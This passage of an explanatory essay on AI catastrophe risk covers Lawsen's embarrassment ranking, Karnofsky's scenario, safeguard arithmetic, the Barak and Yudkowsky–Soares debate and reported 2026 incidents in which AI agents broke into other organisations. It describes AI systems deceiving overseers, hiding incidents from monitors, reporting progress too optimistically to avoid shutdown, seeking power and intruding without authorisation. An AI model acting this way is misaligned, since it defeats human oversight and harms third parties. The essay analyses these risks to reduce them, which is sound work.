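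This study is the most direct evidence for two scales. It deliberately raised e while keeping each model fixed, and measured little change in C. It is weaker evidence about the effect on the wider world, where the same automated methods could speed up capability research, as critics of automated alignment research fear.

The gains also might not last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters if Soares is right that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They expect alignment may improve more slowly than capability once the important failures appear only when a model works independently for days, because each experiment will then take much longer. An automated researcher also can't work on a failure until somebody has noticed it and built a test for it.

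## Catastrophe as a series of mistakes of varying severity

An AI company whose safety research is well ahead of its capability research could still cause a disaster by releasing one model without testing it, because nobody would have used the safeguards that the research produced. Instead of comparing rates of progress, some writers on AI risk therefore ask what mistakes people would have to make for a catastrophe to happen, how easily people could avoid each one, and how much harm each would do. A mistake in this sense is an avoidable act or omission by the people who build, deploy or govern AI.

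*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the word "mistakes" differently. It sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, where mistakes are errors an AI system makes without knowing they will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line, not knowing the line needs maintenance. Someone looking for human mistakes would ask why the operators let the agent run the grid without checking its actions.

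Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI errors to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because there is no adversary and ordinary testing works well. One remedy they propose is making the AI more capable, so the single-scale view fits this danger fairly well.

### Five catastrophes in order of embarrassment

The fullest statement of the alternative is *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, which Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published no later than April 2023. Lawsen describes five ways in which AI could plausibly kill at least 90% of people, and ranks them by how embarrassing it would be to let each one happen. He calls this measure subjective and somewhat unserious. But he thinks forecasters who concentrate on everyone's incentives often miss that people don't always solve easy problems at the first attempt. If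 one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing it requires the mistake to be obvious to everyone who could make it, not just to most people.

The most embarrassing catastrophe on Lawsen's list is misuse. In this scenario, AI models get steadily better at science, while their developers fail to find a reliable way to stop them helping with forbidden tasks. The expertise needed for a catastrophic terrorist attack falls until somebody carries one out. The attacker might jailbreak a model that a company offers online, or obtain a model's weights (the numbers that define it) through a leak, a theft or an open release. This could happen only if an attainable level of scientific knowledge is enough for such an attack, and if spreading that knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Lawsen suspects both are true, but he doesn't explain why because the details could be dangerous.

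Lawsen ranks misuse first because the leading companies can see it coming and already put significant effort into preventing it. He writes that if humanity ends this way, "we weren't even trying". For that to happen, the companies would have to race so hard that they skipped thorough tests, consider any restriction on a model's answers unacceptable, or be so sure that models aren't really intelligent that precautions seemed ridiculous.

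The next case is models that play dangerous characters. Models learn to behave like people, and people sometimes do terrible things when provoked. A model with access to a computer terminal and little supervision could launch cyberattacks, blackmail people or talk them into violence without any human planning it. Sydney, the Bing chatbot, had already threatened to break up someone's marriage. In Lawsen's story, people conclude from harmless episodes like this that models pose no threat, and keep believing this as the incidents escalate. He finds this about as inexcusable as misuse. A company has slightly more excuse, because foreseeing every accident while a large part of the internet prods a model is harder than catching users who openly want help with a crime.

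The middle of the ranking is a failure of oversight, in which no AI system deliberately deceives anyone. Developers train models to do what human overseers approve of, but nobody learns how to supervise work that people can't check. The models perform well on everything people can judge, which mostly means results within about a year, so people hand over more and more control. Drawing on stories by Critch and Christiano, Lawsen describes several ways this could end. AI-run companies could chase short-term profit until they had used up the farmland and drinking water people need. People could get richer on every measure they track while losing all influence over their future. A war or a pandemic could put many systems in conditions unlike their training, causing them to fail together while their overseers were dealing with the emergency.

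People would find it hard to switch such systems off. Events would be moving too fast, society would depend on AI at least as much as it depends on fossil fuels or the internet, and any company that kept humans in charge would lose to less careful rivals. Lawsen worries most that nobody would be able to tell what was happening. Even a slight tendency to avoid shutdown would be enough to make a system describe its progress too optimistically. He compares the mistake to climate change, where short-term thinking combines with a failure to coordinate. People would have a little more excuse than they do for climate change, because training AI to win human approval might turn out to be harmless.

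Lawsen is more forgiving about deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a model learns to plan and to understand its own situation before it has acquired the goals its trainers intended. Pretending to have those goals then earns the same reward as having them, so further training doesn't correct the model. Developers see fewer small disasters than in the oversight failure, and everything seems to be going well until people find that they are no longer in charge. They may have passed the point of no return years earlier, when they gave the model access to a data centre. Lawsen calls this outcome not terribly embarrassing, because people would have followed a usually reasonable rule, which is to require strong evidence of harm before making large sacrifices to prevent something worse.

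The last scenario is a sudden leap in which AI improves itself so quickly that a reliable system of oversight becomes useless overnight. The cause might be a single insight, or a feedback loop that starts once AI has automated most AI research. Lawsen thinks that developers who had working plans for oversight and had made a serious effort to detect deception would not have done so badly, and would just owe an apology to Soares and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned them that nothing they tried would work.

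One reader proposed a catastrophe even more embarrassing than misuse. As a joke, people had already set up open-source AI agents with instructions to destroy the world. In the reader's scenario, an employee of a leading company connects one of these agents to the newest model to win a Twitter argument about whether AI risks are exaggerated.

### Inexcusable mistakes and harmful ones

A "severe" mistake can be one that is hard to excuse or one that does great harm. Lawsen grades mistakes only by how hard they are to excuse, because every catastrophe on his list passes the same threshold of 90% deaths. The table shows the two gradings separately.

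| | Little harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to avoid | A company releases a chatbot that threatens its users | A company releases an untested model that can design a pandemic |
| Hard to avoid | A shopping assistant fails because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen | A company trusts a deceptive model that has passed every known test |

*Unsafe at any AUC* explains a related distinction that safety engineers make between hazards and losses. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and a loss is the harm itself. A company that releases a powerful model without testing it has created a hazard. If the model happens to be harmless, there is no loss, but the decision was just as bad. A regulator that punished only losses would let lucky companies keep taking the same risk.

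How excusable a mistake is also depends on what people know at the time. In Lawsen's account of deceptive alignment, the only deceptive models anyone had seen were toy models that researchers had built to deceive simple overseers. Since then OpenAI's o1, a commercial model, has often deceived in evaluations, so a company that ignored the possibility today would have less excuse. A sudden leap would also be less excusable now, because nobody who has heard Amodei's warning about AI helping to build its successors could call it wholly unexpected. Both mistakes have become more embarrassing since 2023, although the harm they could do is the same.

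Catastrophes also differ in severity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish disasters from which people could recover from three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. By their standard, an attack that killed 90% of people might not be an existential catastrophe, because the roughly 800 million survivors could rebuild. Lawsen counts such an attack as one, because he expects the survivors to be more vulnerable to other dangers and thinks the world they rebuilt would more likely be much worse than today's than much better. People could also permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying, which would be an existential catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard but not by Lawsen's.

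### Karnofsky's account of stumbling into catastrophe

Lawsen judges each catastrophe as a whole, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, follows one catastrophe decision by decision in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. He wants to help readers picture the danger, not to prove that it exists, and he thinks the details of his story are very unlikely to come true. For the story, he assumes that AI able to automate science arrives soon, in a world otherwise like today's.

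It begins with AI systems that answer customers' questions. Some give false information, offer dangerous advice or insult people. Companies train them to behave better, and the problems become rare. Some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody can sell a product that behaves badly.

A few years later, AI systems do much of the work in science, including research on AI itself. They also help with safety research, but companies give that work far less attention and money. Some systems start to fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others that are supposed to make money do so by breaking into bank accounts. Companies respond as they did before, by training the systems against the behavior they caught. Incidents become rare again, but this time the systems have mainly learned to avoid getting caught.

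Karnofsky then imagines an argument inside an AI company. One person points to a chart on which incidents have fallen sharply, especially for the most powerful models. A colleague replies that the models may only have become better at hiding them. The chart can't settle the argument because it counts only the incidents that monitors catch. Suppose monitors catch half of all incidents and the count falls from 100 a month to 10. The true number has then fallen from 200 to 20. But if the newer models hide incidents so well that monitors catch only 5%, the true number is still 200.

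The colleague suggests a series of precautions, and the other person rejects them all. If the company paused, the other person argues, a less careful one would go ahead. If the government regulated every American company, other countries would catch up. Stronger security would take too long, and more safety research would use resources the company needs to keep its lead. Similar arguments take place in many companies, and most of them end the same way.

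By now AI systems manage companies' finances, draft laws and plan military strategy. The warning incidents become more serious. One system robs a bank after other AI systems have disabled the bank's security. A party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and AI systems appear to have bribed or manipulated some of its members. Tools for examining the inside of a model suggest that many systems seek power whenever they can get away with it, but experts disagree about what the results mean. Many people call for a halt, but by the time investigators understand an incident, developers have greatly improved on the AI that caused it. Eventually AI systems hold essentially all the power.

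The story depends on the claim that training a system against bad behaviour can teach it to conceal that behaviour. Karnofsky admits that his argument for this is far from conclusive, and that ordinary training might produce systems that behave as people would want. He thinks catastrophe could follow even if it did. An authoritarian government might steal a leading model and use it to gain permanent power, or companies might sell AI to anyone who would pay until somebody used it to design a weapon that no one could defend against.

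Nobody in the company makes a wild decision, so the catastrophe is difficult to explain by mistakes. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. If each manager responds sensibly to what rivals will do, it is hard to say who went wrong. Karnofsky answers that people could change the situation the managers are in. He recommends common standards enforced on every company, which he compares to fuel economy rules for cars. On that view, the mistake was made by governments and industry leaders who could have agreed on standards and didn't. If no one had the power to bring about such an agreement, the catastrophe was nobody's mistake, and someone looking for mistakes would have missed it.

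### One fatal mistake or several failed safeguards

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on whether one mistake is enough or several have to coincide. Suppose that 20 developers are each able to make a fatal mistake, and that each has an independent 1% chance of making it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one developer halves its chance, the total falls only from 18.2% to 17.8%. If ten of the developers leave the field, it falls to 9.6%. The reading list of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes a version of this problem, which Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse". The more people who can do a dangerous piece of research, the more likely it is that one of them will, even if 99% of experts think it is a terrible idea.

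The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. If a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the total risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue against relying on a single excellent safety technique. One technique with a 1% chance of failing is ten times as risky as three independent techniques that each have a 10% chance.

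The advantage disappears if one cause can defeat all three. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, describes how to include such a common-cause failure for two safeguards. For three, the risk is

c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃,

where c is the probability of the common cause and each q is the chance that one safeguard fails for reasons of its own. With c at 5% and each q at 10%, the total is about 5.1%, some fifty times the risk without the common cause. Better safeguards of the same kind hardly help. Halving each q brings the total down to 5.01%, and so does adding a fourth safeguard. Halving the common cause brings it down to 2.6%. The three weaker techniques are safer than the single excellent one only while c is below about 0.9%.

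In AI, several safeguards might fail together because a deadline leads a company to skip several checks at once, or because a single model does the work, monitors it and tests the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the second case for software. A model that tends to overlook a flaw when it writes a program will also tend to overlook it when it tests the program. The paper cites an experiment in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions shared many failures. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, progress in AI could weaken a set of safeguards even while each one improves. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) finds that defences against jailbreaks also tend to fail together, mostly because some harmful answers are easier than others to get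 out of the underlying model.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends safeguards that use different signals, technologies and sources of power. An AI company could follow this advice by combining a monitor from another developer with human checks and strict limits on what the model can access.

Variety among developers does not reduce risk the way variety among safeguards does. If 20 developers each have a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake, the total risk is about 18% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when they would all make the mistake together or not at all. A shared weakness is therefore worst when it affects all the safeguards around one system.

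*Unsafe at any AUC* notes that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model, partly because the model treats failures as random. Someone trying to misuse an AI system looks for the place where the holes line up, and so would the systems in Karnofsky's story. The 0.1% figure is reasonable for accidents with unrelated causes, but far too low for an intelligent opponent with time to search.

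### Chains of conditions and separate routes

Forecasters also disagree about whether a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together or whether any one of them is enough. Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by listing conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe and multiplying their probabilities. Soares replied that many separate routes lead to catastrophe, so people have to avoid all of them.

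If catastrophe requires five conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the risk is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If survival instead requires people to get past five obstacles, with an 80% chance at each, then 33% is the chance of survival and the risk is 67%. If an analyst then thinks of a sixth factor, also at 80%, the estimated risk falls to 26% when the factor is another condition for catastrophe and rises to 74% when it is another obstacle to survival.

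Both structures can be right at different levels, since each route to catastrophe may be a chain of conditions. Lawsen objects to Carlsmith's method because a forecaster who analyses one chain may miss the others. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about prevention. Blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that route, but an analyst has to examine the other routes, and the weaknesses they share, before drawing any conclusion about the total risk.

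When several routes to catastrophe pass through the same step, that step can matter more than any single mistake. For example, four different mistakes might each have a 25% chance of starting a disaster, which people then have a 50% chance of stopping. The total risk is about 34%. Preventing one of the mistakes lowers it to 29%, while raising the chance of stopping the disaster to 75% lowers it to 17%. Noticing trouble and shutting systems down would be such a step for misuse and failures of oversight, but it would help much less against a leap that made the overseers irrelevant overnight.

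### Two ways to judge one project

Detectors for dangerous requests show where the two frameworks agree and differ. A detector is a separate program that reads users' requests and blocks any that look like attempts to build a weapon. Shah and colleagues include such detectors among several layers of defence against misuse, alongside training the model to refuse, restricting who can use it and protecting its weights from theft.

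A funder who applies the ratio test would approve the project quickly, because the detector makes the system safer without making the model more capable.

A funder who thinks in terms of mistakes would start with the one the detector prevents, which is offering the public a model that helps with an attack. One of Lawsen's readers matched detectors to misuse in this way. The detector doesn't address stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without it, or a deceptive model. The funder would also ask who will use the detector. In the example of 20 developers, suppose that the fatal mistake is a misuse disaster and that the detector halves a developer's chance of causing one. If only the five most careful companies adopt it, the total risk falls from 18% to 16%. If all 20 adopt it, the risk falls to 9.5%. The ratio of safety to capability is the same in both cases. It may therefore be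 better to give the method away, or help a regulator require it, before paying anyone to make it more accurate.

The value of a new safeguard also depends on how much it overlaps with existing ones. Suppose a model's training already stops 90% of dangerous requests. Detector A looks better on a benchmark because it misses only 10% of all dangerous requests, but it misses 60% of those that get past the training, so 6% still succeed. Detector B misses 20% of all dangerous requests, but it removes more of the danger because it also misses only 20% of those that get past the training, so 2% succeed.

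The ratio test has the advantage of making a funder look for side effects. A good detector could speed up the company's next model. In the timing model, bringing the danger forward by a month adds about 0.14 percentage points of risk, so a detector that does this and removes only 0.1 points of misuse risk does more harm than good. Someone who crosses misuse off a list of mistakes could easily overlook the acceleration, which belongs on the list too, as a harm caused by the project.

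The frameworks disagree more about other projects. Protecting a model's weights from theft closes one of Lawsen's two paths to misuse, but the ratio test has little to measure because the model becomes neither better behaved nor more capable. Research on scalable oversight often fails the ratio test because it makes AI more useful, yet Lawsen's oversight failure happens because nobody has made progress on that research. The reader who matched research to Lawsen's five catastrophes listed scalable oversight as the obvious remedy, but worried that some of its most successful applications had only made models better at pursuing goals, not at knowing which goals people want. A funder can look for mistakes to see why the research matters, and use the ratio test to help choose which version of it to fund.

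### Easy problems and the hard last one

Lawsen expected critics to say that his ranking would draw people towards easy problems, and that the hard ones they ignored would kill them anyway. He compares the situation to crossing the Grand Canyon on a tightrope. Trying it without practice is foolish, he says, but dying at the first step because nobody had checked the knots would be even more embarrassing. He adds that he isn't asking anyone to solve the problems in order. The ranking is meant to help people see which catastrophes they are trying to prevent and where they disagree.

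Whether the critics are right depends on how dangerous the hard problem is. Suppose that people must survive an easy problem that has a 10% chance of killing them and then a hard one. If the hard problem has a 99% chance of killing them, solving the easy one raises their chance of survival only from 0.9% to 1%, so they should spend nearly all their effort on the hard one. If the hard problem has a 5% chance of killing them, solving the easy one raises their chance of survival from 85.5% to 95%. Soares is close to the pessimistic end of this range, so it makes sense for him to put conceptual alignment research first. Someone more optimistic can reasonably start with the easier problems.

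The cost of reducing each risk also matters, and it changes as work proceeds. In a hypothetical case, misuse carries a 2% risk, and each million dollars spent on it halves the remaining risk. Deceptive alignment carries a 10% risk, and a million dollars removes a twentieth of it. The first million reduces risk by one percentage point if spent on misuse and by half a point if spent on deception. The second million reduces it by half a point either way. If the second also goes to misuse, a third does more against deception. An easy problem deserves priority only while it is still cheap to reduce and nobody else is reducing it.

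Leaving the hard problem until last also has risks. If it needs serial research, as Soares believes, starting late could be fatal. Karnofsky's story suggests that fixing easy problems can also hide the hard one. Each round of training in his story removes the incidents that people could see, and people then cite the falling count as a reason to go faster. A company could reduce that danger by keeping some of its tests out of training, so that a model that had only learned to pass the familiar tests might still fail the others.

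## Whether lesser mistakes lead people to prevent greater ones

Viewing catastrophe as a series of mistakes is reason for hope only if the less severe mistakes come first and people act on them. Many technologies became safe this way. In Karnofsky's story, the less severe mistakes do come first, but companies draw the wrong lesson from them. A deceptive model might make no visible mistake before the fatal one.

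### The safety loop

Nielsen uses the term "safety loop" for the process by which harm leads people to make a technology safer. His main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. By his account, three Comets crashed in the first year, and the aircraft never really recovered. Other manufacturers paid close attention and quickly learned to build much safer jets. The danger was immediate and obvious to passengers, so every manufacturer had a commercial reason to remove it.

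Learning from lesser mistakes can fail at several points. Someone has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause. The people who could fix it need a reason to do so, and the fix has to reach everyone who uses the technology before something worse happens. People also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. Aircraft designers could take this for granted, since failures like the Comet's left nearly all of humanity alive.

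Nielsen thinks the loop often works poorly when harm is slow, hard to measure, thinly spread or suffered by people who never bought the product. Lead in petrol, asbestos and CFCs all began as miraculous new technologies that met little resistance. The loop's strength varies even among visible dangers. Boeing gets extensive press coverage for incidents in which nobody dies, while carmakers face very little scrutiny, and cars remain much more dangerous than airliners. For problems such as acid rain and the ozone hole, societies had to build special arrangements outside the market. Nielsen suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which a relentless public watchdog would analyse every safety incident and eventually keep a database of them.

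AI companies can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that insults its users drives away customers, so its maker will want to fix it. If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may never have been a customer, and the maker may do less about it unless courts, regulators or the press apply pressure.

### The case for growing harms

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarises its view of superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in the long discussion that followed. He accepts that AI could become powerful enough, and embedded deeply enough in the economy, to cause an extinction-level disaster if it turned malicious. But he thinks people would probably see failures of growing size before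 it reached that point.

He pictures a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. An early model does the work of an intern, a later one does the work of a junior employee, and still later ones manage teams of other models. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

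This argument depends on how often concealment fails. Suppose, for illustration, that models with hidden aims have 10,000 opportunities a year to reveal them. If they do so once in every 1,000 opportunities, their chance of going unnoticed all year is about one in 22,000. If they do so only once in every 100,000, it is about 90%. Barak's confidence is justified if concealment is about as error-prone as the rest of what models do, but not if it is far more reliable.

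Waiting in silence would also require an odd set of motives. An early model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and leave the attempt to one of them. Barak points out that AI systems can do many bad things short of a takeover, and he expects any tendency to pursue their own aims covertly to change gradually between generations. If the world were heading for extinction, he would expect the harm from AI to grow exponentially, much as its capabilities do. Extinction would then come only after people had missed many chances to prevent it.

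These chances are useful only if people respond faster than the harm grows. Suppose the worst AI accident of each year does ten times as much damage as the worst of the year before, starting at $10 million. The damage reaches $10 trillion after six years, with five accidents in between. If people take two years to build a working safeguard after an accident, the worst accidents will do a hundred times as much damage by the time it is ready.

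Barak concedes that people might explain the failures away and still end up in a very bad situation. He also allows that superintelligence may require a completely different approach from today's, in which case lessons from the failures might not apply to it. He thinks that would be a reason to expect superintelligence later and to worry less about developing the current kind of AI.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has defended trial and error on broader grounds. She draws on the writer Virginia Postrel's idea that societies progress through many decentralised experiments and corrections, and she worries about safety plans that rely on central control. If a single authority chose the wrong safety method, it could not compare its experience with a rival's. But with more experimenters, more people could make a fatal mistake, as in the previous section's example of 20 developers.

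### An attempt that allows no retry

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. Before, an AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, so people survive its failures and can learn from them. After, an AI or a group of AIs would succeed if it tried, so its alignment has to hold the first time.

An online supplement to their book, quoted by a participant in the discussion of Barak's post, compares the problem to choosing a co-worker named Bob as dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused the position. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

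An AI that wants power likewise has a reason to behave well Before and to stop behaving well After. Researchers could try to imitate After in a laboratory by making a model believe it could take over. To know whether the imitation was good enough, they would need a theory of how the model thinks, and they could test that theory fully only by giving a model the real opportunity. The model's successors might also think differently. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as some designers of space probes have, but only when they understand very well what they are building. They believe AI researchers are far from that level of understanding.

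Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty. Each failure may lead people to improve their monitoring, but they can't find out whether it works against an AI capable of defeating them until losing would be fatal. One of Barak's critics adds that a capable AI with plans for a takeover would be foolish to reveal them early. If so, the systems that people catch are mostly the less dangerous ones, and catching them is weak evidence that monitoring would catch the rest.

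Barak answers that "takeover" is not a single event, because abilities such as hacking and weapons design will probably reach dangerous levels at different times. Researchers therefore keep generalising from problems they have already faced to the next, only slightly harder one. Another participant notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between Before and After doesn't by itself show that alignment will fail.

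The comparison with a machine is weakest for the trait that matters most, an AI's willingness to cooperate. Moving a machine to Australia should not change how it works, but an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop cooperating once it had the power to win. An AI with the right goals would not, so the two sides mostly disagree about how well people can judge an AI's goals while it is still weak. Barak's critics note that training methods often look good when applied lightly and go wrong when pushed harder. Barak accepts that results can worsen with scale, but he expects researchers to see the decline if they keep measuring.

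An AI might also reveal itself by acting too soon. If it had a 10% chance of taking over and expected a more powerful AI to replace it, it might decide that this was its best opportunity to try. People would then have a 90% chance of surviving to learn from the attempt. That would be an extremely clear warning, though a dangerous one, and it still wouldn't show how an AI would behave if it were almost certain to succeed.

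One critic proposes that companies not advance the frontier until their present models almost never fail at alignment in tasks within their ability, meaning that they almost never lie, refuse improperly or delete users' code. This condition can be checked without waiting for a disaster. The critic sees little reason to trust alignment methods in the hard case if they don't work in the easy one. But another participant warns against the habit of driving failure rates towards zero, because a falling rate looks like progress even if the cause of the failures remains.

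### When trial and error breaks down earlier

The no-retry argument is about the final attempt, but Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes how learning can fail long before then. In most technical fields, people try a design, fix what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this method works for AI alignment. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where the method fails, and he wants researchers to concentrate on those.

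The best-known reasons people might fail to learn from lesser mistakes are a sudden leap in capability and a deceptive model, but Wentworth considers some simpler reasons more robust. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers respond by writing programs that fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers have as much trouble as before.

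He thinks RLHF has the same flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging the answers. It corrects some faults but selects for others that people tend to overlook, even in a model too weak to plan any deception, so he calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. The flattery that OpenAI found in its 2025 update of GPT-4o partly supports his view, since training for approval can produce such behaviour, but in that case people did notice it.

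People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home, finds that it works as promised and shares the plans. Nobody asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and more tests of how well it produces electricity would not have led anyone to ask.

A second AI could volunteer the warning, but people might be unable to judge it. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder and watches an enemy prepare some. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test it himself, but only by following a procedure he doesn't understand, given to him by an adviser he has no reason to trust.

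Leaded petrol, the historical case, solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people. That would have taken a large test lasting decades, which is what the public's use of it amounted to. Wentworth suggests that AI could do similar damage, such as slowly making people more aggressive or less intelligent, and leave them less able to deal with whatever came next.

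Trial and error gives no useful answer for some goals. Wentworth quotes Christiano's contrast between persuading someone to vote for a candidate and helping that person decide how to vote. A campaigner can try many messages and count the votes, but the count doesn't measure whether the voters got the society they wanted. AI systems that learn from measurable results could become much better at persuading voters than at helping them decide.

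These examples show that trial and error can fail, but it usually works in part. Researchers can often turn a problem they can't test directly into smaller ones they can test. For instance, they can plant a fault in a model and see whether their tools detect it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers with a fairly powerful and mostly controllable AI could work step by step towards one that fully accepts human correction. It reaches no firm answer, and it still calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and says the attempt would probably fail.

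Wentworth's advice to concentrate on the worlds where iteration fails also depends on how much research can achieve there. Suppose there is a 70% chance that iteration can work for AI, and that people survive in 90% of those cases but in only 10% of the others. The total risk is 34%, and 27 points of it come from the cases where iteration fails. But a project that raises the chance of survival by five percentage points lowers the total risk by 3.5 points if it helps in the cases where iteration works, and by only 1.5 points if it helps in the cases where iteration fails.

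### What four warnings are worth

A small model combines the arguments of both sides. Suppose AI produces four warning shots before a catastrophe, and that acting on any one of them would prevent it. If people act on each with an independent probability of 70%, they ignore all four in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of cases. Now add a 5% chance of a catastrophe that comes without warning. The total risk is

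1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.3⁴) ≈ 5.8%.

Almost all of the total risk comes from a catastrophe without warning. If the probability that people act on each warning rose to 90%, the total would fall only to about 5%. Halving the risk of a catastrophe without warning would lower the total to 3.3%. So even if Barak is right that nearly every route to disaster gives plenty of warning, the rare exceptions could deserve most of the attention.

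That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that people make a new decision each time and that whatever they do works. The table shows the results under weaker assumptions, again with invented figures.

| Response to the four warnings | Chance that all four fail to help | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| People act on each with a probability of 70% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| The same, but only half of their actions remove the cause | 18% | 22% |
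| A shared pressure has a 20% chance of making them ignore all four; otherwise they act on each with a probability of 87.5% | 20% | 24% |
| The probability of acting falls from 70% to 50%, 30% and 10% as they ignore one warning after another | 9.5% | 14% |

In the last three rows, more of the risk comes from warnings that people ignore or mishandle than from a catastrophe without warning. Some of Barak's critics think the second row describes the present, because they see companies patching one failure after another without addressing the underlying problem. The third row represents a common-cause failure, which competition between companies could easily produce. The best evidence for the last row comes from organisations that ignored warnings about other technologies.

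### Organisations that learn to ignore warnings

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure sets off others before anyone can step in. He concluded that catastrophic accidents are normal in such systems because they follow from the design. If he is right, learning from accidents offers limited protection, since the next one may come from a new combination of small faults.

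*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) builds mainly on the work of another sociologist, Diane Vaughan. Normalisation of deviance is a gradual process in which people depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they come to see the departure as normal. It can happen without anyone knowingly risking other people's lives. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind it: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps information from the people who need it, and the erosion of independent oversight.

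Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For years engineers had openly recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, which had already been delayed several times, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the freezing weather. By then, people who urged caution had to prove that a flight was unsafe, whereas earlier others had to prove that it was safe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

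A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If every launch carries a 4% chance of disaster, a programme still has about a 38% chance of completing 24 launches without one. The evidence is even weaker in AI, because each new model differs from the earlier models whose record people cite.

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report. In 1979 a valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings, and the operators made important decisions without understanding the state of the reactor. Part of the reactor's core melted. Perrow's theory explains why the faults combined as they did. Barkett and colleagues add that relevant information existed within the organisation but never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it.

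The Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate the loss of independent oversight. During development, Boeing gave the flight-control software described earlier more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and managers at the agency overruled its engineers when they raised concerns. The software forced down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and of an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Even in the industry that Nielsen considers a model of the safety loop, the first fatal crash did not lead people to remove the danger in the five months before the second.

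All three cases are disasters, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They show how organisations come to dismiss warnings, but not how often they do so. An estimate would also have to count the forgotten warnings that led to repairs. A review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries found similar dynamics in every one, so the pattern is at least not limited to a few famous failures.

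Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies at once. The companies compete intensely, treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and separate their safety teams from the people who decide on releases. They also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft. NASA and Boeing had decades of experience and mature procedures to depart from, whereas in a new field, whatever companies currently do becomes the standard.

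More rules alone would not solve this, because people can follow every procedure while their idea of acceptable risk drifts. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who can delay a release and who do not answer to managers with a deadline to meet. They want companies to reply in writing to safety objections and to produce new evidence for each generation of models. They also propose outside investigators who publish their findings in full, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes. In the model of four warnings, such measures would help keep the chance of a response from falling with each ignored warning.

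### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Its staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities.

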